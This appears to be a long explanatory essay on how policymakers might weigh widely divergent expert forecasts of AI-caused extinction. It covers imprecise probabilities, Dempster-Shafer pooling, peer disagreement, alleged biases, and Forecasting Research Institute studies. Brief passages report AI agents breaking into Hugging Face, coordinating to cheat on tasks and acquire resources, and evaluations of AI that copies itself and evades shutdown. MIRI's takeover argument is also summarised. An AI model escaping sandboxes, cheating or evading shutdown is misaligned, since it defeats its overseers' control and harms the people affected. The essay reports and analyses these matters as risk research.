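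Other philosophers reject Elga's argument for different reasons. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* argues that Elga has not made the case. Roberts's *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013) holds that the argument fails if imprecise opinions are a kind of vagueness, like the vagueness of "tall". One way to develop that idea is to say that every exact probability the person might have requires taking at least one bet, so they must take one, although nothing settles which bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory could describe beliefs correctly even if it led to awkward sequences of choices. People who cannot rank two careers or two friendships can also make awkward sequences of choices, but few would conclude that every pair of goods can be ranked.

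A government that uses ranges should take Elga's argument as a practical warning, though it doesn't refute their use. Suppose the government is considering two measures. The first is the restriction that costs 1% of the value of the future and is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. The second gains 1.5% but adds back the risk that the restriction removes, so it is worthwhile if the chance is below about 3%. Together they gain about 0.5% and leave the risk unchanged. With a range of 0.12% to 20%, two agencies that considered one measure each could both say no, even though a government that considered the measures together would see the gain.

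### Belief and Plausibility

A range can also come from asking each expert for more than one number. In a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn recommends asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one. The first answer gives Belief, the strength of the evidence for a claim, and the second gives Plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

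With the half-seen die, the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance about the three unseen faces. Lohn writes this as the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which lists support for, support against and ignorance.

Support for and against a claim need not add up to 1. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses a suspect, the accusation gives 0.8 support for guilt. The other 0.2 does not support innocence, because an unreliable witness may accuse the right person by luck.

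Asking forecasters for both Belief and Plausibility would reveal cases like Lohn's example, in which estimates of 0.1% and 25% rest on the same support for catastrophe. Both groups have a Belief of 0.0005, but Plausibility is about 0.5 for the sceptics and nearly 1 for the concerned group. If real forecasters differed in this way, they could stop arguing about the case for catastrophe and concentrate on the case against it.

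### Combining two experts

Lohn uses two imaginary experts, who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, to show how to combine triplets. The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%.

Suppose the two experts' support for catastrophe is 0.15 and 0.2, and the analyst treats the remaining 0.85 and 0.8 as support against it. The experts' combined support for catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their combined support against it is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict, which comes from pairing one expert's support for catastrophe with the other's support against it. **Dempster's rule** removes the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. No ignorance remains, so the Plausibility is also 0.042. **Yager's rule** treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.03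 + 0.29 = 0.32.

If the analyst instead treats the 85% and 80% as ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe. The Belief rises to 0.32 and the Plausibility to 1, and the two rules agree because the experts' evidence doesn't conflict. An analyst could also decide that each expert is only 30% reliable and move the other 70% of each answer to ignorance.

The table adds the same calculations for the two groups at 0.12% and 20%, treating each as one expert.

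| Reading of the remainder | Rule | Experts at 15% and 20%: Belief | Plausibility | Groups at 0.12% and 20%: Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Support against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Support against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.043 | 0.54 |
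| Support against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 | 0.042 | 0.55 |

Different methods of combining the two groups' estimates give results that are further apart than the estimates themselves. Dempster's rule with no ignorance puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptics' figure. Treating the probability that each group does not assign to catastrophe as ignorance gives a Belief of 20% and a Plausibility of 100%. An analyst could support almost any policy by choosing among these methods.

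Dempster's rule gives such low numbers because it assumes that the experts have independent evidence and, in effect, that they both started at 50%. On that assumption, an expert who says 20% has found evidence against catastrophe, and two such experts together have found more. If the experts at 15% and 20% had started at 1%, the same reasoning would give about 81% rather than 4.2%.

Lohn recommends a version of geometric pooling for experts who disagree about the same evidence, which is probably the better description of the sceptical and concerned groups. This rule gives the two 30%-reliable experts a Belief of 0.052 and a Plausibility of 0.75. Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always preferable, that some produce paradoxes, and that the variety of results is "an important shortcoming".

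Working backwards from a stated probability to a triplet is also difficult. Lohn's formula, which leaves out ignorance, gives 25% both for a forecaster with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], who has almost no evidence either way, and for one with [0.25, 0.75, 0], who has no ignorance at all. Lohn adds that someone who says 25% may be reporting a Belief, with the triplet [0.25, 0, 0.75]. The formula would give that person a probability of 100%, because they have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, but it is hard to believe that anyone reasons this way.

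The two extra questions, which nobody has yet put to a large group of AI forecasters, would avoid this guesswork. But people might find them harder to answer than a question about probability, since they have had less practice, and Lohn accepts that they too are attempts to "quantify the unknowable". It would also be hard to reward honest answers. Forecasting contests use scores such as the Brier score, under which people expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. Mathematicians have proved that no single-number score rewards honesty as strictly for sets of probabilities. Without such a score, a forecaster who is unsure has little reason not to give a range so wide that no outcome could count against it.

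### Ranges and distributions

Someone who is uncertain about a probability can also give a distribution, which assigns a weight to each value the probability might have, as Bates's simulation of AI risk did. A distribution contains information that a range leaves out. Gärdenfors and Sahlin give the example of two tennis matches. In one, a spectator knows nothing about the players, and in the other, the spectator knows that one player is much better but not which. In both cases, the chance that the player serving first will win could be almost anything, but in the second it is probably close to 0% or 100%. Unlike a range from near 0% to near 100%, a distribution could show that AI risk is like the second match, which would support Bates's advice to find out first whether the risk is high or low.

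The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the weights. An analyst who knew only that the chance of catastrophe was between 0.12% and 20% might treat every value in the range as equally likely, which gives an average of 10%. Another analyst with the same evidence might treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, which gives 3.9%. Climate modellers face the same difficulty when they know little about how ice behaves in clouds. If they treat all values for how long the ice stays in a cloud as equally likely, they imply that some values for how fast it falls are more likely than others. Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that analysts can rarely justify.

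Only the average matters to a government that maximises expected value. Both averages are above 2%, so it would adopt the restriction that is worthwhile above that level. If the restriction were worthwhile only above 5%, the decision would depend on the analyst's choice of weights.

The limits of a range are somewhat arbitrary too. Anyone who thinks 3% is too exact should also wonder why the range starts at 0.12% and not 0.1% or 0.2%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. It also mentions Lyon's (2017) compromise of adding a best guess to the range. A government that has to act could similarly publish the range it considers reasonable and, separately, the weights it used to reach a decision. Critics could then see which part of the decision rests on evidence and which on judgment.

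## The view that some forecasters are simply mistaken

A government that publishes a range of estimates treats both ends as reasonable, but many people at one end think the other is unreasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the evidence shows that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Yann LeCun thinks it shows that the danger is negligible. All three think the question has a fairly definite answer and that many forecasters have got it wrong. If they are right about that, a government should try to find out who is mistaken rather than average the estimates or keep the whole range.

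### The case for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's statement of its position. *The Problem* calls human extinction the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every capacity, with anything like their current understanding. It first argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In Go, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. It then argues that a superintelligent AI would very probably pursue goals, and very probably the wrong ones, because companies train these systems without understanding how they work inside. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such goals would bring the AI into conflict with people, and that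 people would lose easily.

Soares gave an unconditional figure in October 2026. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance "that we don't have a decade" at more than 50%. He thinks the outcome is avoidable because governments could stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Soares compares his confidence to being sure that Magnus Carlsen would win a chess game without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. This answers people who estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of steps, because many different chains could end in catastrophe. But the comparison assumes that the AI would be an opponent and that it would be much stronger than humans. Most people who grant both assumptions will accept the conclusion, and most of the dispute is about the assumptions.

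In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares regard the division among experts as a sign that AI is still an immature field, at a stage like alchemy. Immaturity usually makes a technology safer. Physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb. But AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding them.

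The supplement contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, where nearly all the scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. The comparison is not quite right, because those scientists would have agreed about what such a war could do but not necessarily about how likely it was, whereas AI experts disagree about whether the dangerous event will happen at all.

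A forecaster can consistently think that the field resembles alchemy and be nearly certain of catastrophe, if a good outcome requires precise knowledge and a bad one does not. An alchemist's ignorance is a good reason to expect that an attempt to make gold will fail. Whether building superintelligence is similar depends on how hard it is to give an AI acceptable goals, which is the point LeCun disputes.

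### The case for almost no risk

In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says there is "no question" that machines will eventually match humans in all domains. Even when AI systems are better researchers than people, he expects that "we will still be their boss". He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

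LeCun gave his reasons at a conference in July 2025, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He argued that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not reach human-level intelligence, and that the systems that do will arrive gradually. In his view, engineers will first build something about as clever as a rat or a cat, giving them time to learn how to make it safe. He proposes a design that searches for ways to achieve a stated objective but cannot take any action that violates its built-in guardrails. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish for power, and CoinGeek quotes him as saying that it "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". This does not directly answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that an AI could come into conflict with people over almost any goal, without wanting power for its own sake.

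LeCun compared the chance of an AI system harming at least some people to the chance of one's next flight blowing up. He attributed the safety of jetliners to decades of work on their reliability, and expected AI to become safe in the same way. But engineers improved aircraft partly by studying crashes, and nobody could study an extinction. LeCun's argument therefore depends on engineers learning enough from smaller failures first. He acknowledged that choosing the right objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thinks solving it is feasible.

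The two positions conflict less than they seem to from the probabilities alone. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence built with present methods would be catastrophic, while LeCun thinks present methods cannot produce it. He gives little reason to think a superintelligent language model would be safe, and he calls the prompt that sets such a model's objective "a very weak specification". Much of his case for safety concerns a different design, so it would not apply if language models did lead to superintelligence.

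LeCun has since made exceptions to his low opinion of current systems. In 2025 he listed reasoning and planning among the things language models could not do well enough. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI mostly reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These exceptions are important because people build AI largely by writing software. He still maintained that progress is too gradual for a superhuman AI to appear suddenly and rule humanity.

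Each side can also fit the same events into its own view. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Soares thought the incident had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year, describes agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. LeCun said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

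### Why rational people should not agree to disagree

According to Aumann's theorem, people with the same priors must agree once their rationality and their probabilities are common knowledge, even if they have seen different evidence. The theorem seems to rule out a disagreement like this one. Common knowledge is a demanding condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

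The theorem works because people can infer something about the evidence behind a stated probability. Suppose Ann and Bob both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Ann sees evidence that is nine times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not, and moves to 50%. Bob sees separate evidence that is three times as probable, and moves to 25%. When they compare estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives 3 to 1, so both move to 75%. This is higher than either estimate before they compared, while the average of those two estimates is only 37.5%.

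LeCun and Soares have not converged, so at least one assumption must fail for them. LeCun and some of the people who warn of catastrophe clearly lack common knowledge of each other's rationality. He told Forlini that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is "completely deluded", and nobody would infer much about the evidence from the probability given by someone they thought deluded. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that people's honest probabilities can be hard to make common knowledge, because the obstacles to sharing data also apply to sharing estimates.

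Their priors probably differ as well. In Aumann's theorem, a person's prior covers everything they might learn, including how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. If Soares thinks the Hugging Face attack was five times as probable if AI is likely to escape control as if it is not, and LeCun thinks it was equally probable either way, their priors differ. The attack should raise Soares's estimate and leave LeCun's unchanged. The theorem does not settle whether one of them is wrong to hold his prior.

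### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have asked what someone should do on learning that an equally good judge disagrees. They call two people peers on a question if both have equally good evidence and are equally likely to answer it correctly. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly and work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks neither should stay confident, even if one of them did the sum correctly.

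Adam Elga defends a strict version of the conciliatory view, on which people should give a peer's judgment as much weight as their own. If the forecasters who said 0.01% and 95% were peers, neither should keep their estimate. Averaging their probabilities would give about 48%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds would give about 4%. The view therefore implies that forecasters who stay at the extremes are making a mistake, unless they have good reason to think that their critics are not their peers.

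Such reasons are easy to find. Christensen allows that if the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, it would be reasonable to assume the friend had made a mistake. Elga thinks that people in long-running moral and political disputes often do not count each other as peers, because they also disagree about many related questions. LeCun and Soares disagree about what language models can become, how suddenly progress will come and whether engineers can control an AI's goals. Each therefore thinks the other is wrong about many related questions.

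Christensen would object that this list is part of the dispute. He thinks a person should judge an opponent's reliability on grounds independent of the reasoning in question, because otherwise anyone could dismiss a critic just for disagreeing. The rule is sensible when friends disagree about how to split a restaurant bill, since they can point to how well each has done such sums before. It is harder to apply to AI, because if LeCun and Soares set aside every question on which they differ, they may have little left to judge each other by.

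Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view. Suppose the evidence supports 2%, and one forecaster reads it correctly while a peer reads the same evidence as supporting 40%. If they split the difference, both will say 21%, and the first forecaster will gain nothing from having reasoned well. Kelly thinks a peer's disagreement is some reason to doubt oneself, but that the original evidence still matters, so the forecaster who read it correctly can stay closer to 2% than the other can to 40%. This seems right as an account of who is justified, but it is hard to use as advice because both forecasters will believe they judged correctly.

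A government starts without an estimate of its own to defend. On the conciliatory view, it could learn a lot by identifying which forecasters are peers and weighting them equally. On Kelly's view, it would also have to examine the evidence itself. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise ask readers to assess the arguments and treat explanations of the disagreement as "an afterthought".

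### Whether the evidence allows several answers

Philosophers disagree about whether two people who reason well from the same evidence must reach the same credence, or degree of belief. Roger White argues that the same evidence cannot make it rational to believe a claim and also rational to disbelieve it. If it could, a juror who had heard all the evidence might as well take a pill that produced a belief in guilt or innocence at random, since either belief would be rational. Philosophers who think evidence can permit several credences reply that people weigh it by different standards. One scientist may care more about a theory's simplicity, and another about how closely it fits the data. On this view, a juror has reason to think that following such standards leads to the truth, but no reason to think that taking the pill does.

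If White is right and the rational response to the evidence about AI is an exact probability, then when two people have that evidence and one gives 0.12% and the other 20%, at least one of them has made a mistake. On this view, the spread of estimates is due to error, and a correct probability exists even if nobody can tell who has given it. All the published estimates could be wrong. Nobody can use a probability in a decision without identifying it, so anyone who attributes the disagreement to mistakes must also show which forecasters made them.

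The rational response might also be a range. If so, all forecasters who give exact numbers are in error, partly because they claim more precision than the evidence supports. People who think a range should replace a single probability hold a similar view, but they usually treat the experts' estimates as reasonable attempts at something difficult.

If the evidence permits several credences, 0.12% and 20% could both be rational responses to it. The forecasters might then disagree without anyone being mistaken, and their disagreement would not show that the evidence is uninformative. A minister who used 0.12% could not prove that a colleague who used 20% was irrational, because they might have had different starting points.

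A position between these two is probably the most plausible. The evidence could allow reasonable people to say 3% or 6% without making both 0.01% and 95% reasonable. Most people who accept that forecasters can reasonably hold different priors would still reject some priors as absurd, such as certainty that AI will be harmless. If so, the spread in published estimates reflects both legitimate differences and error, but nobody has a good way to measure how much of each.

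There is also reason to expect the most extreme estimates to be wrong even if every forecaster is honest and unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse* points out that the highest of many estimates tends to be too high, and more so in a larger group. Suppose forecasters' odds are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The highest of five estimates will then typically be about 15 times too high, and the highest of a hundred about 300 times. The lowest will be too low by similar factors. On these assumptions, Yudkowsky's 95% and LeCun's 0.01% could both be poor estimates of a risk near 4%, with the odds off by a factor of about 440 in each case. But both men have worked-out arguments, so it would be strange to treat their estimates as random errors.

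### The biases each side alleges

People who think their opponents are mistaken usually explain the mistake by a bias. Most of the charges can be turned around.

| Source of bias | How it could raise estimates | How it could lower them |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | People who fear AI go to work on AI safety | People who think AI too dangerous to build stay out of AI research |
| Commercial interest | Fear can lead to rules that burden a company's competitors | Fear can lead to rules that burden the company itself |
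| Group identity | A high p(doom) shows commitment to a cause | Scorn for "science fiction" shows that one is a serious engineer |
| Scoring | A forecast of zero can receive an unlimited penalty | If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast |
| Unprecedented events | A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely | People find it hard to believe in something that has never happened |

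Narayanan and Kapoor make most of the charges in the middle column. They say that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that people who expect enormous effects may expect some to be terrible. They describe AI safety as an insular community in which a high p(doom) has become a mark of identity. They also suspect that people worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They say there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and don't discuss them.

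In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, makes the charge about identity more personal. He describes the young lab employees who warn of extinction as naive people who often aren't really engineers, and says that when they resign, they get attention and feel virtuous. That may be true of some of them, but it does not fit Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Soares has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years, which suggests that he is sincere, though people can sincerely hold beliefs that come largely from those around them.

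The charge of commercial interest is equally awkward. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun accuses companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI effectively illegal, which would hurt their competitors. But he also told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims could be true if the warnings damage the industry while helping one company in it, but the second makes it less likely that companies issue the warnings for profit. LeCun has a commercial interest too. His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. It would gain if investors came to believe that language models were a dead end.

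The charge that scoring inflates forecasts is weaker than it looks. Some forecasting sites use the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of their range, though they say in a footnote that the score actually rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10% should report about 3.4%. That is far above the middle value, but it is also the probability they should use for a bet, so the score has not inflated it. And the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts of extinction, which favours answers near the expected consensus rather than high ones.

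It is hard to tell sensible doubt about an unprecedented event from mere reluctance to believe in it. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes, under the heading "Really? Really?", a scenario co-written by Scott Alexander in which an AI kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander, who has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three, could reply that every new kind of disaster sounds absurd beforehand. It is reasonable to doubt such a specific story, since each added detail makes it less probable, but this is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction in some other way.

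If all these charges are true, an official should give less weight to each side's estimates, but would still not know the probability. Even if Soares would say "more than 50%" whatever the evidence, that would not make the risk low.

To correct the estimates, the official would need to know how large each bias is. The concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. If the concerned group has overstated the odds of catastrophe tenfold, its corrected estimate is about 2.4%. If the sceptics have understated them tenfold, theirs is about 1.2%, and the two groups nearly agree. If only one group is biased, and its odds are off by a factor of about 200, the answer is the other group's median. The official could reach any of these answers by assuming different biases, and would usually need to know the right probability already to choose the right ones.

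In other fields, comparing forecasts with outcomes reveals the size of a bias. Narayanan and Kapoor note that if election forecasters consistently favoured incumbents, everyone would notice after a few elections. Forecasts of extinction cannot be checked this way. An official who suspects everyone's motives can still examine their arguments, because a biased person can give a sound argument. What LeCun or Soares has to gain does not affect whether language models can lead to superintelligence or whether engineers can build guardrails that work.

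## Whether debate and shared evidence bring the estimates together

If one side has missed or misread the arguments, a long, well-run discussion should expose the mistake and bring the estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried such discussions twice, in the 2022 tournament and in a smaller study the next year. The results bear on the first two steps of the argument from disagreement: that competent people with the same evidence give very different probabilities, and that their estimates would be close if the evidence supported a particular probability.

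### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, it had 169 forecasters and four stages. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. They first made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, they could read another team's reasoning and revise their forecasts again.

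The organisers could not pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody will know the answers for decades. They instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. A forecaster who expects the others to think hard and answer honestly can best predict their answers by thinking hard about the question too. The method works less well for forecasters who believe the others are wrong, since they earn most by predicting the others' answers rather than giving their own.

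The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the institute also tried paying bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other people's forecasts accurately. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Those who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This might mean that good judges see less danger, but people with typical opinions also find it easier to guess what others think.

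Parts of the design made persuasion harder. Much of the discussion took place in written comments, and one participant recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness". A reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so some superforecasters may have had few experts left to argue with.

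Karger and colleagues suggest that the estimates may not have moved because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they run little risk of being embarrassed by later events. The lack of movement would be puzzling, they write, if participants were ideal reasoners weighing clues about the distant future. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they might soon have been proved wrong. The same people overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

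Neither pattern is decisive. Someone who thinks that AI becomes dangerous only after it surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. People often overestimate how many others agree with them, even when their opinions are well founded. The explanation should also apply to the sceptics, who can expect no more feedback about 2100 than anyone else.

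Part of the disagreement seems to have little to do with AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. If some people generally expect more disasters than others do, debating AI will not remove that difference.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

After the tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the case for AI risk, and that a few months was too little time to absorb it while also discussing a dozen other topics. The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, was a fair test of this idea. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. A version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

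The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder. Moderators ran about 35 one-hour video calls between members of the two groups. The sceptics also read a series of essays on the case for concern and questioned specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

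The estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 barely moved.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170, a much smaller change on a logarithmic scale. Even that probably overstates the effect of the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six cited the policy response to AI as their reason. OpenAI had just released its language model GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to react. Only one of the six mentioned learning something about the arguments, namely how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

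Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the groups did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about questions broader than AI.

Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew that sceptics thought extinction would take many separate failures and that killing everyone would be hard. The sceptics knew that their opponents saw rapid progress and no reliable way to give an AI acceptable goals. However, sceptics listed far more often than the concerned group the argument that even an unlikely danger deserves caution if it is terrible enough. The concerned group had less need of it because they did not think the danger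 unlikely.

A person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But if the sceptics' estimates were low because they had never heard the case for concern, 80 hours should have raised them by more than 0.02 percentage points.

### What could change their minds by 2030

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's estimates, and the outcomes of nearly all of them would be known by 2030. They narrowed these to 33 for quick forecasts and studied a few in more depth. For each, participants gave the chance that the event would happen and their probability of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if it did not, using the rule that a person's possible future estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must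 average to their present one.

The value of a question depends on how likely the event is and on how far it would move someone. Let *p* be a forecaster's present probability of catastrophe and *c* the chance of the event. Let *p₁* be the forecaster's probability of catastrophe if the event happens and *p₀* the probability if it does not. The expected information from learning the answer is

c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

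where D measures the size of a change on a logarithmic scale:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, the person's estimate will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer to this question would provide about 2% as much information as learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The questions that ranked highest for the concerned group were about as informative. When each participant chose their own best question from the list, the median was 5% for the concerned group and almost 10% for the sceptics.

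The table gives each group's median answers for some of the events. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not average out as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 23% |
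| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to controlling AI's goals | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 24% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 17% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 19% |
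| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

Some much-discussed topics had almost no bearing on the estimates. Neither faster economic growth by 2030 nor a law requiring companies to test AI systems before release would change the median estimate in either group. Concerned participants cared most about progress in controlling AI's goals, while sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or actual harmful behaviour.

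For each group, the most informative question that could be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This need not be conformity, since a sceptic who hears that superforecasters have become worried can assume that they saw good evidence. But the median sceptic would learn nothing if the five safety researchers changed their minds. Neither group gives much weight to what the other side's experts think, which limits how far any survey of experts could bring them together.

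Both sides can learn from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before, so Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each answer would reduce the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

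In one typical pair, whom the study calls Blake and Yael, Blake puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will hardly move, so the gap will widen to about 30 points. If they do not, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to about 19 points. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds gives a pooled probability of 22%, which makes the expected gap about one point smaller than today's. On the study's logarithmic measure, answering the question removes about 5% of the disagreement.

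This small expected narrowing depends entirely on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely the finding is. By Yael's probabilities, the gap will on average stay at 22.7 points, because a consistent person doesn't expect their own estimate to move in a particular direction. Blake thinks the finding is less likely and so expects Yael's estimate to fall to about 21%. If they agreed on how likely it is, neither would expect the gap to narrow in percentage points.

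Much of the 5% figure follows from arithmetic rather than stubbornness. A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. Seven years is also a short part of the period up to 2100. Nobody asked participants how their estimates would change if several surprising things happened together, which might close far more of the gap than any one of them.

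The answers were not very stable either. Participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second much worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said the incidents would raise the chance to 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, lower than the median if the incidents did not happen. Individual answers after an hour included 6% and 90%, perhaps because a disaster can show that AI is dangerous but can also frighten governments into controlling it.

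Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would raise their estimate of catastrophe by 2100, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five. Some reasoned that AI able to produce such growth would be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must have learned to control it. More evidence will not reliably bring estimates together if people disagree about whether it should raise or lower them.

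### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The groups also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, that AI will cause at least one of several severe harms in the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average self-reported wellbeing to below 4 out of 10.

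| When one of the severe harms first occurs | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

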